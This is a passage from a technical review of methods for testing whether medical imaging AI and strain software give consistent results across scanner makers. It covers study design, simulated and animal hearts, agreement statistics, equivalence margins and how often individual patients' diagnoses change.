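### Separating the maker from the collection

Elyasi and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of the scanner's maker. The Unity collection contains both GE and Philips images, so they could train on one maker's images and test on the other's within the same collection. The table gives Dice scores for the standardised images.

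| Training images | Tested on Unity GE (16 images) | Tested on Unity Philips (312 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Unity, GE only (140 images) | 0.911 | 0.894 |
| Unity, Philips only (1,701) | 0.893 | 0.922 |
| CAMUS, all GE (1,600) | 0.577 | 0.606 |
| EchoNet-Dynamic, Philips and Siemens (14,930) | 0.818 | 0.841 |

Within Unity, networks trained on the other maker's images scored only slightly lower than those trained on the same maker's images, by 0.018 on the GE images and 0.029 on the Philips ones. The small number of GE training images may explain part of the second drop. Scores fell much more when the training images came from the same maker but a different collection. The network trained on GE images from CAMUS scored 0.577 on Unity's GE images, slightly less than on Unity's Philips images. The network trained on EchoNet-Dynamic did far better on the same GE images, although its training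 images came from Philips and Siemens scanners. It also had nine times as many training images as the CAMUS network.

With only 16 GE test images, a single failure can change the result. If the Dice score for one image fell from 0.9 to 0, the average would fall by 0.056, three times the apparent drop from training on Philips images. The Consensus collection is even less informative because it has only two GE images.

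Pooling the collections doesn't isolate the effect of the scanner's maker. A network trained on all the Philips images scored 0.823 on all the GE images, compared with 0.930 for a network trained on GE images. This is mostly a comparison between CAMUS and the other collections, because 200 of the 218 GE test images came from CAMUS, where every image came from a single hospital, scanner model and probe.

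Elyasi and colleagues' results suggest that the scanner maker was not the main reason for the failures in these collections. But they couldn't separate the maker's effect from the collection's, so the results don't show that changing makers is harmless.

A small loss of Dice overlap doesn't guarantee a small change in a biomarker either. Suppose a ventricle holds 100 ml when full and 40 ml after contracting, giving an ejection fraction of 60%. If a program overestimates both volumes by 10%, the ejection fraction is still 60%. If it overestimates only the contracted volume by 10%, the ejection fraction is 56%. These two cases can't be told apart from the overlap scores alone.

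### Scores that move past a fixed threshold

A model can rank patients equally well on two scanners and still give some of them different diagnoses. Suppose three patients with a disease score 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80 on scanner A, while three healthy people score 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies everyone correctly. If scanner B lowers every score by 0.2, the order stays the same and the AUC is still 1.0. But the three patients with the disease now score 0.35, 0.45 and 0.60, so the model misses two of them.

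Pritha and colleagues found a similar gap between ranking and diagnosis. Their deep network ranked patients better than chance on each scanner left out of training. But at a threshold of 0.5, it identified cirrhosis no more accurately than calling every patient free of it, which was right for 62%, 39% and 48% of patients on the three scanners. The best threshold for each scanner would have raised these figures to 64%, 74% and 71%, but finding those thresholds required the patients' true diagnoses. The scanner may not be the only cause, since 0.5 was a default setting that might also have worked poorly on the training scanners.

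Developers can detect this problem by reporting, for each scanner, the share of diseased patients the model correctly flags and the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. Counting only how many patients it flags isn't enough, because one scanner may be used for sicker patients. If the same people have been scanned on both machines, testers can count how many change category between the two scans.

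### Predicting the maker from the image

Researchers sometimes look for scanner effects by training a classifier to identify the scanner or its maker from the image or from the biomarker model's internal features, the numbers the model calculates on the way to its result. If the classifier succeeds, the image or features contain information about the scanner, but the biomarker may not use it. For example, if one maker prints its logo in a corner of the image, a classifier can identify that maker every time, while a strain program that crops out the corner gives the same result with or without the logo. Elyasi and colleagues found that networks could distinguish the study's image collections largely by cropping, framing and other superficial clues.

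Pritha and colleagues could identify the scanner from every set of internal features they tested, with AUCs from 0.857 to 0.998. Across 13 sets, those that made the scanner easier to identify did not perform significantly worse on scanners left out of training. With so few sets, a modest relationship is still possible, but how easily the scanner could be identified was a poor guide to which model would work on a new scanner.

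A measure may still depend on the scanner even if a classifier fails to identify the scanner's maker. The classifier may have had too few training examples or been designed to detect the wrong kind of pattern. It can also miss a difference between two scanner models or software versions from the same maker, because both have the same label.

Removing the information that a classifier uses to identify the scanner or hospital doesn't necessarily make a biomarker more reliable. Pritha and colleagues also studied microscope images of lymph nodes from four hospitals. They rescaled the features for each hospital until a simple classifier could no longer tell the hospitals apart. For one model, the AUC for detecting tumours at a hospital left out of training then fell from 0.977 to 0.929. The rescaling may have removed information about the tumours along with the differences between hospitals. In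 the liver data, a more flexible classifier could still identify the scanner almost perfectly after similar rescaling, so the result of this check also depends on which classifier is used.

Differences between patients can completely hide a scanner's bias. Suppose scanner A's patients have a true average GLS of 17% and scanner B's patients average 19%, with the same spread around each average. If the program reads 2 points too high on A and correctly on B, both groups' readings will average 19%, and nobody could identify the scanner from the GLS readings. But a patient who moved from A to B would appear to lose 2 points of strain even if their heart had not changed. To find the bias, researchers need readings from both scanners for the same patients, or a trustworthy reference measurement for each group.

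## Designing a study that can separate scanner, software and patient

When two groups of patients have different average readings, the cause could be the scanners, the analysis software or the patients themselves. Researchers can tell these apart only if they plan beforehand which patients go on which machine and which program analyses each recording, because no later calculation can separate the effects of two factors that always changed together.

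### What to settle before the first scan

Investigators should state in the study plan which of the four meanings of "vendor-independent" they will test, because the work required ranges from opening a handful of recordings to scanning the same patients on every device.

The plan should also name each device and fix the version of the program under test. If the developer updates the program halfway through, the study will have tested two different products. The patients should resemble those in whom doctors will use the measure.

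The equivalence margin has to be based on how doctors use the measurement. If the margin for the average difference in GLS were 2.4 percentage points, a change of scanner could by itself lower a patient's GLS from 20% to 17.6%. That is a 12% relative fall, at which doctors may consider heart-protecting drugs, so the margin should be well below 2.4 points. The margin for differences in individual patients can't be that strict. Two scans on one machine can already differ by about 2.5 points with current strain software, so with a smaller margin a machine would fail even when compared with itself. Developers should set both margins before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose margins that the results meet.

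### When each hospital has its own maker

Old scans from several hospitals, sorted by the scanner's maker, are the cheapest data but also the easiest to misread. Suppose an AI program measures ejection fraction with an average error of 3 points in patients whose images are clear and 7 points in patients whose images are poor. Hospital 1 uses only maker A's scanners and hospital 2 uses only maker B's. The table shows two possible situations.

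| | Clear images, hospital 1 | Clear images, hospital 2 | Extra error caused by scanner B | Average error on A | Average error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False vendor effect | 80% | 30% | None | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Hidden vendor effect | 30% | 80% | 2 points | 5.8 | 5.8 |

In the top row, the program works equally well on both scanners but seems 2 points worse on B because hospital 2 has more patients who are hard to scan. In the bottom row, it is 2 points worse on B but seems to work equally well on both because the patients at hospital 2 are easier to scan.

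Comparing only the patients with clear images would give the right answer in both cases, 3 points against 3 in the top row and 3 against 5 in the bottom row. But this works only if someone recorded image quality and the difference in quality came from the patients. If scanner B itself produces poorer images, adjusting for image quality removes part of the effect the study was meant to find.

Something like the top row may have happened in *AI-Enabled Accurate Non-Invasive Assessment of Pulmonary Hypertension Progression via Multi-Modal Echocardiography* (2025), which tested a program that estimates blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Its average error was 9.8 mmHg in 164 patients scanned on GE machines and 7.6 mmHg in 73 scanned on Philips machines. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the training data, of which 72.7% came from Philips and only 15.5% from GE. However, human specialists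 also did worse in the GE group, with an average error of 11.0 mmHg, compared with 9.6 mmHg in the Philips group. Their gap was 1.4 mmHg and the program's was 2.2 mmHg, so a good part of the program's gap may come from patients who were harder to measure rather than the training data.

Differences between datasets can also be mistaken for differences between vendors. When Elyasi and colleagues grouped heart scans by their measured features, the GE images from the CAMUS dataset were separate from the GE images in two other datasets. The GE images in those two datasets were largely mixed with the Philips images from the same datasets.

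Adding hospitals doesn't help isolate the scanner's effect if they all use scanners from one maker. *Self-Supervised Ultrasound Representation Learning for Renal Anomaly Prediction in Prenatal Imaging* (2025) used images from several specialist hospitals, but all of them used GE Voluson scanners. A single hospital with scanners from several makers can be more informative, because patients and working habits vary less within one hospital than between hospitals. However, staff may still send the sickest patients to the best machine.

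Sorting the scans by maker can also be difficult. The archive behind *EchoDino* has labels for GE Vingmed Ultrasound, GEMS Ultrasound and GE Healthcare, which could be miscounted as three companies. In one of its cohorts, 700 studies are labelled TomTec, which is a software firm. Some studies have no label, and others contain images from more than one system.

### What each design can show

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
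|---|---|---|
| Same files through several packages | Differences between packages | Effects of the scanner |
| Same patients on every scanner, one package | Effects of the scanner on that package's results | Which reading is right, or how another package would do |
| Full grid: same patients, every scanner, every package | Scanner effects, package effects and how they combine | Accuracy, unless there is a reference |
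| Phantoms | Errors against a known value | Effects of real anatomy and disease |
| Synthetic images | Errors of the software against a known value | Effects of anything the simulation leaves out |
| Hospital data sorted by maker | Accuracy in each maker's own group of patients, if there is a reference | Whether the maker caused a difference |
| Training with one maker left out | How well a training method copes with a new maker | Whether one patient gets the same result on two scanners |

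Running the same files through several software packages doesn't require scanning patients twice. It can also test the effect of an export setting, such as frame rate. *Speckle tracking echocardiographically-based analysis of ventricular strain in children* analysed recordings of 108 children in six ways, including with TomTec's program at both the original frame rate and 30 frames per second.

An AI program sold to many hospitals will receive images from whatever scanners they own, so its results need to be compared across every maker's images of the same patients. Hashemi, Farsiani and colleagues (2024) used this design with conventional software in *Effect of cross-platform variations on transthoracic echocardiography measurements and clinical diagnosis*. They scanned 40 volunteers on a Philips and a Canon machine and analysed the three-dimensional recordings from both with TomTec's program.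 GLS averaged 16.0% on the Philips and 14.4% on the Canon, and the limits of agreement for Philips minus Canon were −7.9 to 11.1 points.

The study didn't repeat any scans on the same machine, so it can't show how much of that very wide range is ordinary variation between scans. The average difference of 1.6 points is also weak evidence, because it only just reached significance (p = 0.04) and was one of more than 15 comparisons.

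A full grid is the most informative design because the effects of scanner and software may not simply add up. Here are invented average GLS readings for one group of patients:

| | Package P | Package Q |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 20% | 18% |
| Scanner B | 19% | 15% |

A study that used package P on scanner A and package Q on scanner B would find a difference of 5 points. The whole grid shows that moving from scanner A to scanner B lowers the reading by 1 point under package P and by 3 points under package Q, so the scanner's share of the 5 points depends on the package.

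In practice, the grid of scanners and packages usually has gaps, because many makers' packages can't read a competitor's files. *Post-systolic shortening index by echocardiography evaluation of dyssynchrony* (Saijo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used three makers' scanners and five packages but covered only five of the 15 possible combinations. Only the GE and Philips recordings went through more than one package, and no package analysed more than one maker's recordings. The one-room strain study by Balinisteanu and colleagues has the same kind of gap.

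Pritha and colleagues left devices out of training in their liver study. This method addresses the most ambitious claim, that a program will work on devices nobody has tested. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) extends the method to 13 CT scanners. For each scanner left out, researchers train on one other scanner, then two, up to all 12, to see how much each extra scanner helps.

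To support a claim about makers, a study would have to set aside all of a maker's scanners at once, because a related scanner left in the training data could make the test too easy. The results also apply to the training method rather than to a finished product, since each round produces a different AI model and the developer will probably sell another one, trained on all the data.

A looser version of this design is to test on a whole collection that the developers kept out of training. Qin, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement*, tested their outlining program on kidney images from nine scanner models at one Canadian centre and described the result as "vendor-agnostic generalization". The program scored 87.9 out of 100 for overlap with the correct outline when given a box around the target, and 61.0 when given only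 a single point. SAM2, a general program with no ultrasound training in this comparison, scored 81.6 with a box, so much of the 87.9 was due to the box.

The kidney result is still good evidence that the program works on images from an unfamiliar hospital. It provides little evidence about unfamiliar manufacturers, because the training data already included scanners from all the major ones. An average over nine scanner models could also hide a poor result on one of them, and each model's images may come from different patients.

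### Simulated hearts with known strain

Researchers who scan patients can usually show only that two devices disagree. Phantoms and simulations also let them determine which device is wrong, or whether both are. Aldehani and colleagues scanned a breast phantom with two machines, and both measured all eight balls in it as softer than they were. Comparing the machines only with each other could not have revealed this error.

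The strain task force began with computer-generated heart images. D'Hooge, Barbosa and colleagues (2016), in *Two-dimensional speckle tracking echocardiography*, report errors below 10% of the true value for the commercial packages, or less than 2 percentage points for a GLS of 20%. Repeated measurements with the same package agreed to within 5%. However, the images were rather easy to track because the heart muscle was brighter than everything around it, and the simulated heart couldn't have a weak segment.

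Alessandrini, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017) created a harder test in *Realistic Vendor-Specific Synthetic Ultrasound Data for Quality Assurance*. They aligned a computer model of a beating heart with each of a set of real recordings from seven makers' scanners. They then filled the picture with about 2 million sound-scattering points, set each point's brightness from the real recording, and moved the points in the heart wall according to the model. Finally, they simulated an ultrasound scan of the moving points, using probe settings that the makers had disclosed in confidence. Each simulated recording looks like one from a particular maker's scanner, but its true strain is known at every point. Seven makers, three views and five patterns of motion (one healthy and four with a blocked artery) gave 105 recordings.

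Alessandrini and colleagues tested one research tracking program on these recordings. Its average error in segmental strain was small for every maker, between −0.6 and 1.4 points. But on Samsung-style images the slope between measured and true strain was only 0.33, so two segments whose true strain differed by 12 points would have measured values about 4 points apart. On Toshiba-style images the slope was 0.77, and the measured difference would be about 9 points. A program can have almost no average bias on a scanner and still badly understate the difference between healthy and diseased muscle. A study that included only healthy hearts could miss this problem.

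The simulation also has limits. Alessandrini and colleagues generated the images with their own software rather than the vendors'. The model's healthy heart contracts less than a real one, and its damaged areas always fill whole segments, which makes them easier to find. Aligning the model with each recording also changed the true strain slightly, so each measurement must be compared with the true strain for its own recording. Several commercial packages may be unable to open the files because they require their vendor's own format.

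In *Quality Assurance of Segmental Strain Values* (2021), the task force tested commercial packages on simulated infarcts (areas of dead heart muscle) at four levels of image noise. The average error for a single segment ranged from 3.3% to 11.2% depending on the vendor. The packages were better at recognising segments that stretched when they should have shortened, with areas under the curve from 0.80 to 0.96.

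Newer simulations are more realistic. In older ones, according to Judge and colleagues, the speckle changed too little from frame to frame, which made tracking too easy. They measured how quickly the speckle changed in real recordings, simulated each recording once, compared the two, and corrected the simulation before running it again. Because they trained a tracking program on the simulated videos, a fair test of that program would need real patients, as in their own validation, or a different simulator. Otherwise, the program might do well because it had learned patterns specific to the simulator it was trained on.

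### Ten pig hearts on three scanners

Animal hearts let researchers test real scanners on real tissue and compare the results with a known true value. For *Mitigation of Variability among 3D Echocardiography-Derived Regional Strain Values*, researchers mounted ten pig hearts on a moving base and put a balloon inside the left ventricle of each. A pump filled and emptied the balloon 60 times a minute. Three small crystals sewn into one segment of the heart wall measured how the distances between them changed, which gave the segment's true strain along the heart and around it.

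The researchers imaged every heart on a GE, a Toshiba and a Siemens scanner at stroke volumes of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 ml, for a total of 150 recordings. They analysed each recording with the scanner maker's own package and then with TomTec's. The table gives the size of the bias relative to the crystals, presumably in percentage points of strain, and the intraclass correlation between scanners.

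| | Makers' own packages | TomTec for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, strain along the heart | 2.9 to 6.7 | 9.3 to 10.2 |
| Bias, strain around the heart | 1.8 to 6.1 | 9.1 to 10.9 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.55 | 0.79 |

Using one program brought the three scanners' measurements closer together but moved all of them further from the true values. Without the crystals, the common program would have looked like an improvement, but whether it is one depends on how the measurements are used. A steady error of 10 points does little harm when a doctor only wants to know whether a patient has changed since a scan on another machine, but it would make any cut-off taken from other software useless.

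The common program's results didn't differ significantly between scanners, but this doesn't prove that they agreed, and the difference in strain around the heart was close to significant (p = 0.06). A different observer operated each maker's package, so differences between observers may explain some of the disagreement between packages. They probably explain only a small part of it, because different observers using the same package agreed well. Agreement could also be worse in living patients, because the hearts were passive, the images were excellent, and the crystals covered only one segment.

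### Choices that decide whether the result is believable

**Scan order.** Each patient should be scanned on the machines in random order, as in the one-room strain study. Saijo and colleagues always used the GE scanner first, so any effect of waiting would look like a difference between GE and the other two makers. Hashemi and colleagues alternated the order from day to day, which largely avoids this problem.

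**Reading order.** The standards of the person analysing the recordings can also change during a study. In Hashemi and colleagues' study, one cardiologist reported a thickened mitral valve in 28 of the 40 volunteers from the Philips images and in 5 from the Canon images. A second cardiologist reported 15 and 2. The researchers attribute this to the Philips images' stronger contrast, which seems likely given the size of the gap. But the cardiologists read all of one maker's recordings first and the other's a week later, so a change in their standards could have contributed. Reading both makers' recordings together in random order would have ruled this out.

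**Repeat scans.** Each patient needs at least two scans on every device, with the probe removed in between. In the ON-Harmony study of brain MRI, described in *Proceedings for the Inaugural Meeting of the International Society for Tractography* (2026), 20 volunteers travelled between up to eight scanners from Siemens, Philips and GE. Measurements varied much less between repeat scans on one scanner than between people, but differences between scanners were often as large as differences between people. The survey *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) recommends using travelling volunteers because they minimise the bias from each site having different patients.

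Repeat scans take time. Hashemi and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for scanning on two machines, which left no time for repeats. One compromise is to repeat the scans in only some patients. In ON-Harmony, nine of the 20 volunteers had five extra scans on the same scanner.

**Operators.** If each machine has its own operator, a study can't separate the operator's effect from the machine's. Having one operator scan a patient on every machine isolates the machine's effect, and using several such operators for different patients shows whether the result depends on one person's skill. In the study by Balinisteanu and colleagues, 15 sonographers each scanned their own patients on every machine. An estimate for ordinary practice also requires a second operator to scan some of the same patients.

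**Range of disease.** Saijo and colleagues measured how much of the heart's shortening happens too late, after the aortic valve has closed. In 16 healthy people, the five packages' averages ranged from 1.4% to 2.9%, not a significant difference. In 18 patients with amyloidosis, they ranged from 3.8% to 8.5%. The highest average was about twice the lowest in both groups, so the packages may have disagreed by the same proportion in healthy people, but on values too small for the study to detect the difference. A study of only healthy volunteers would have missed a difference that matters in patients.

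**Poor images.** Researchers often leave out patients who are hard to scan, as Wang and colleagues did in their comparison of left atrial strain software. This makes the analysis easier but removes the patients in whom scanners and programs are most likely to disagree. If the program is meant for everyone who comes to a clinic, the study should enroll consecutive patients and also report the results from poor images separately.

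**Failed measurements.** Suppose a program gives a result for all 100 patients on scanner A but for only 80 on scanner B, and 76 of those 80 pairs agree within the margin. The developer could report 95% agreement, even though only 76 of the 100 patients could have switched scanners safely. Failure rates differ between programs. Saijo and colleagues had 1,260 heart segments to measure. On the same GE recordings, GE's package failed in 26 segments and the independent EchoInsight failed in 3. On the Philips recordings, one of the Philips packages failed in 72. In the pig hearts, the researchers dropped six readings because of poor tracking, five of them from the Siemens system.

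A program can report a number for a segment it tracked badly, so a low failure rate isn't always a good sign. The study plan should define failure in advance and set how many times the operator may retry. Balinisteanu and colleagues allowed five attempts to correct the tracking before excluding a segment.

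## Analysing cross-vendor data and setting the pass mark

When patients have had repeat scans on several devices, analysts can estimate how much of the variation between readings comes from each source. The usual model treats a reading, y, as a sum of five parts:

y = overall mean + patient + device + patient-by-device + repeat error

Suppose GLS averages 17.4% across all patients and devices. One patient's true GLS is 2.0 points above average, and her scanner reads 0.1 points low for everyone. It reads another 1.2 points low for her, perhaps because its software handles a shadow from her ribs poorly. Random repeat error adds 0.5 points to today's scan. Her reading is 17.4 + 2.0 − 0.1 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 18.6%. If the sonographer repeats the scan on the same machine, only the repeat error changes. On another machine, the device part (−0.1) and the patient-by-device part (−1.2) change as well.

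Ye, Lim and Huang (2022), in *Statistical considerations for repeatability and reproducibility of quantitative imaging biomarkers*, describe a model of this kind, in which each part follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The standard deviation of each part, written σ, leads directly to the repeatability and reproducibility coefficients:

RC = 2.77 × σ(repeat)

RDC = 2.77 × √(σ²(device) + σ²(interaction) + σ²(repeat))

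The factor 2.77 is 1.96 × √2. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, and the √2 accounts for the errors in both readings being compared. The patient's contribution cancels because it is the same in both readings.

Suppose σ is 0.5 points for the device, 1.0 for the interaction and 0.9 for repeat error. The RC is then 2.5 points and the RDC is 4.0. Removing every average difference between devices would lower the RDC only to 3.7, because the interaction and repeat error would remain.

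Repeat error has to be measured from new scans, because most AI programs return exactly the same number when they analyse the same file twice. A developer who only reran the program would get an RC of zero.

The model also assumes that errors are equally large in all patients. This does not hold for liver stiffness, because readings differ between scanners far more for stiff livers than for soft ones. When errors grow in proportion to the reading, Ye and colleagues recommend analysing the logarithms of the readings, so that the limits become percentages. If repeat readings have a standard deviation of about 8%, the RC on the log scale is about 0.22, so a second reading could be 20% lower or 25% higher than the first with no real change.

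### Splitting up the difference between GE and Philips

The 2025 head-to-head strain study reports enough to estimate the interaction for a pair of packages. In 62 people, the bias for endocardial GLS (Philips minus GE) was −0.1 points, with limits of agreement from −4.0 to 3.9. The limits are 7.9 points apart, which is 2 × 1.96 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of the differences is about 2.0 points.

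The study also gives the standard error of measurement for each package, which is another name for σ(repeat), as 0.78 points for GE and 1.03 for Philips. Balinisteanu and colleagues print its formula as √(1 − ICC), where ICC is the intraclass correlation, but the usual formula multiplies this by the standard deviation of the readings. GE's ICC is 0.951, so the printed formula gives 0.22 instead of 0.78. The published values make sense if the readings had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the researchers evidently included the factor in their calculations and left it out of the text. The printed formula would put GE's RC at 0.6 points instead of 2.2.

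The difference between a GE reading and a Philips reading of the same patient contains two interaction parts and two repeat errors. The bias is the same for everyone, so it adds nothing to the spread:

σ²(differences) = 2 × σ²(interaction) + σ²(GE repeat) + σ²(Philips repeat)

4.06 = 2 × σ²(interaction) + 0.61 + 1.07

This gives a σ(interaction) of about 1.1 points, slightly more than the repeat error of either package. Averaging many scans on each machine would remove the repeat error but leave the interaction, so about one patient in five would still differ by more than 2 points between the two systems.

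The estimate of 1.1 is rough, for several reasons:

- The repeat scans on each machine were about a minute apart, while scans on different machines could be much further apart within a two-hour session. Any change in the heart during that time counts as interaction.
- The comparison between vendors used the better of each person's two recordings. These may have contained less repeat error than the calculation assumes, in which case the interaction is larger than 1.1.
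- The calculation assumes that the interaction varies equally on both systems and that the errors are independent.
- The interaction belongs to the combination of scanner and software, which the study couldn't separate.

### Statistics that don't show agreement

Correlation does not show whether two vendors' measurements agree. The figures above imply a correlation of about 0.85 between GE and Philips. If every Philips reading were 5 points lower, the correlation would still be 0.85, but the average patient would have moved from borderline to clearly abnormal. Bland and Altman called the use of correlation to judge agreement misleading in 1986, but the practice continued. *Application of Bland-Altman Method in Comparing Transrectal and Transabdominal Ultrasonography* cites earlier studies of prostate volume with correlations from 0.84 to 0.95. It compared ultrasound through the rectum with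 ultrasound through the abdomen, using limits of agreement, and concluded that the two methods did not agree.

The **intraclass correlation** is the share of the variation in readings that comes from real differences between patients, so a varied group raises it, as in the West China liver study. True GLS in the head-to-head study had a standard deviation of roughly 3.4 points, which gives an intraclass correlation between GE and Philips of about 0.85. In a group of healthy volunteers with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same two systems would have an intraclass correlation of about 0.53, even if their readings differed by just as much for each person. A developer could therefore raise the figure by recruiting more people with very weak hearts.

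Gerke, Holm-Vilstrup and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016), distinguish reliability from agreement. Reliability is the ability to tell patients apart despite measurement errors, and the intraclass correlation measures it. Agreement concerns the size of those errors, which a doctor needs to know when one patient's reading changes.

For two devices, Ye and colleagues suggest the concordance correlation coefficient, which also penalises bias. In the example, it would fall from 0.85 to 0.44 if the Philips readings were 5 points lower. But the coefficient still rises when patients differ more from one another, so it can't replace the limits of agreement.

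An ordinary t-test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true average difference between devices were zero. Data from a small or noisy study are rarely surprising by this standard, so the test will often find "no significant difference" between devices that differ a lot. The table compares the GE and Philips result with two invented studies. The differences have a standard deviation of 2.0 points in all three.

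| Study | Patients | Average difference | t-test | 90% interval | Within ±1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, small | 5 | 2.0 | Not significant (p = 0.09) | 0.1 to 3.9 | Not shown |
| GE and Philips | 62 | −0.1 | Not significant (p = 0.70) | −0.5 to 0.3 | Yes |
| Invented, large | 1,000 | 0.2 | Significant (p = 0.002) | 0.1 to 0.3 | Yes |

The t-test is misleading in both invented studies. It shows no statistically significant difference in the small study, where the true difference could be almost 4 points, and a significant one in the large study, where the difference is too small to matter.

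Correcting for multiple tests makes a non-significant result even weaker evidence of agreement. Balinisteanu and colleagues compared nine packages for endocardial strain, which makes 36 pairs, and used a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence of a difference for each pair. This is sensible in a search for differences because it limits false alarms, but it also makes real differences easier to miss.

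### Testing whether the average difference is small enough

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the average difference between devices is at least as large as the equivalence margin, and the data have to rule this out. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to show that the difference is above the lower end of the margin and the other that it is below the upper end. The devices pass if both tests succeed. *Statistical method for the determination of equivalence of automated test procedures* points out that, unlike the t-test, this method doesn't favour samples with a large standard deviation. A noisier study has a wider confidence interval and is more likely to fail.

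*Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* (Shieh, 2022) also describes a simpler form of the same test. Analysts calculate the 90% confidence interval for the average difference and check whether it lies entirely within the margin. They use 90% instead of the more familiar 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% chance of error.

For GE and Philips, the standard error of the average difference is 2.0 / √62 = 0.26 points. The 90% interval is −0.1 ± 1.67 × 0.26, or −0.5 to 0.3. The head-to-head study tested for differences, not equivalence, so there is no published margin to apply. The pair easily passes with an illustrative margin of 1 point, which is well below the 2.4-point fall at which doctors may consider heart drugs.

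It would narrowly fail with a margin of 0.5 points, because the lower end of the interval is −0.53 before rounding. Choosing a margin of 0.6 after seeing the data would turn that failure into a pass.

The margin also determines how many patients a study needs. If the differences between devices average zero and have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, a study with about 35 patients has an 80% chance of passing a margin of 1 point. A margin of 0.5 points requires about 140 patients. A developer who recruits too few patients will probably fail the test even if the devices agree perfectly on average.

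A claim that covers several named devices has to hold for every pair, and six devices make 15 pairs. Because one failed pair is enough to reject the whole claim, investigators can test each pair at the usual 5% level without a Bonferroni correction. Requiring every pair to pass also makes good products more likely to fail, so the study needs more patients than a comparison of two devices does.

### What happens to individual patients

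The average difference in GLS between GE and Philips is only −0.1 points, but doctors treat individual patients, and the differences between patients' paired measurements have a standard deviation of 2.0 points. For a patient with a GLS of 18%, a relative fall of 15% is 2.7 points. About 18% of patients whose hearts haven't changed would have measurements that differ by more than that after a switch between the two systems.

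If the switch is from GE to Philips, about 10% of patients would show a false fall of that size and 8% a false rise. The false falls could lead to unnecessary treatment, and the false rises could hide real damage. Among patients who stay on one system, the figure is 1.4% for GE and 6.5% for Philips, about 4% on average.

Correcting the bias would not noticeably change the 18%. Removing the interaction would reduce it to about 4%, the same as for patients who never switch. Averaging two scans on each machine would reduce it only to about 13%.

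These percentages depend on the differences being normally distributed, with the same spread at every level of strain. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* notes that limits of agreement require the same assumptions, which researchers can check by plotting each patient's difference against the average of the two readings. With 62 people, sampling error gives the standard deviation a 95% interval of 1.7 to 2.4 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 27%. Even 12% is about three times the average for patients who stay on one system.

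Drug regulators have faced a similar problem, because a generic drug can have the same average effect as the original but work differently in some patients. Shieh explains that equivalent averages don't guarantee that individuals can safely switch. Tests of individual equivalence instead check whether a chosen share of the differences, such as the middle 95%, lies within a margin.

The common version of this test puts a confidence limit around each end of the range. For GE and Philips, the range would extend from about −4.9 to 4.7 points, so the pair would pass only with a margin of nearly 5 points. Shieh shows that this version is stricter than intended and offers an exact one. For two groups of 20 patients, when 80% of differences must fall inside the margin, the exact version requires a test statistic of at least 6.45 instead of 8.00. In the strain example, the exact test would lower the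 required margin only slightly.

Repeat scans on one machine can already differ by about 2.5 points, so a pass mark for the extra harm caused by a switch is more realistic. For example, investigators could require that no more than 10% of stable patients differ by over 2.7 points after a switch. To meet this, GE and Philips would have to reduce the interaction from 1.1 points to about 0.7, assuming the repeat error stayed the same. Doctors would have to judge whether 10% is acceptable, based on what they do next. A false alarm does little harm if they repeat the scan before prescribing anything.

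Pass marks for repeatability should also allow for sampling error. Suppose a developer has to show that a package's RC is at most 2.5 points. If 62 patients are each scanned twice, the true RC could plausibly be 18% higher than the estimate, so the estimate has to be 2.1 points or less. GE's endocardial RC of 2.2 would narrowly miss.

### Scores and categories from AI models

Many AI biomarkers produce a risk score or category instead of a physical measurement. If the score is a probability, it should be well calibrated on every device, meaning about 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 should have the disease.

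If investigators scan the same patients on every device, they can detect some errors in the scores without knowing who has the disease. Suppose the scores average 0.20 on scanner A and 0.28 on scanner B. The share of patients with the disease is the same for both scanners, so unless the gap is due to chance, the scores are wrong on at least one of them. Investigators need the diagnoses to find out which. They should also compare predicted and actual rates separately for low and high scores, because a model can be right on average even when its low scores are too low and its high scores are too high.

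For categorical outputs, the measures to compare between devices are sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the model flags) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag). Both should be calculated at the single threshold that the product will use in clinics, because a separate threshold for each scanner would hide a shift in scores between scanners.

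Similar figures still don't show that a patient can switch. In this invented example, 50 patients with a disease have a scan on each of two machines:

| | Flagged on B | Not flagged on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged on A** | 34 | 6 |
| **Not flagged on A** | 6 | 4 |

The model flags 40 of the 50 patients on each machine, so its sensitivity is 80% on both. Yet 12 patients (24%) get a different result when they change machines. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired categories, would show no difference, because it only compares the number of patients flagged on A alone with the number flagged on B alone, and both are 6. The share of patients whose result changes is therefore a better guide to interchangeability.

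That share needs to be compared with the share of patients who change category between two scans on machine A. If 20% also changed between those scans, switching machines would add few changes. If only 4% did, most of the changes would come from switching machines. The share also depends on how many patients are near the threshold. Someone who measures 18.5% on GE, just inside the normal range that Thomas and colleagues give for GLS, has roughly a 12% chance of an abnormal reading below 16% on Philips. For someone who measures 23%, the chance is close to zero. A study with mostly patients far from the threshold will find few changes of category and make the devices look more interchangeable than they are.

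Equivalence tests also work for sensitivity and specificity, but they can require many patients. In *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments of Machine Learning*, Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026) calculated how many people are needed to compare an AI model's performance between two groups. They studied fairness between social groups, but the same calculation applies when each scanner is used for a different group of patients.

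Equivalence here means that the ratio of the two groups' sensitivities is between 0.80 and 1.25. If sensitivity is 75% and the disease affects a quarter of patients, a study needs about 900 patients for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the groups are the same size, and about 2,600 when the smaller group has only a tenth of the patients. If the disease affects 1% of patients and the smaller group has a quarter of all patients, the study needs about 30,700.

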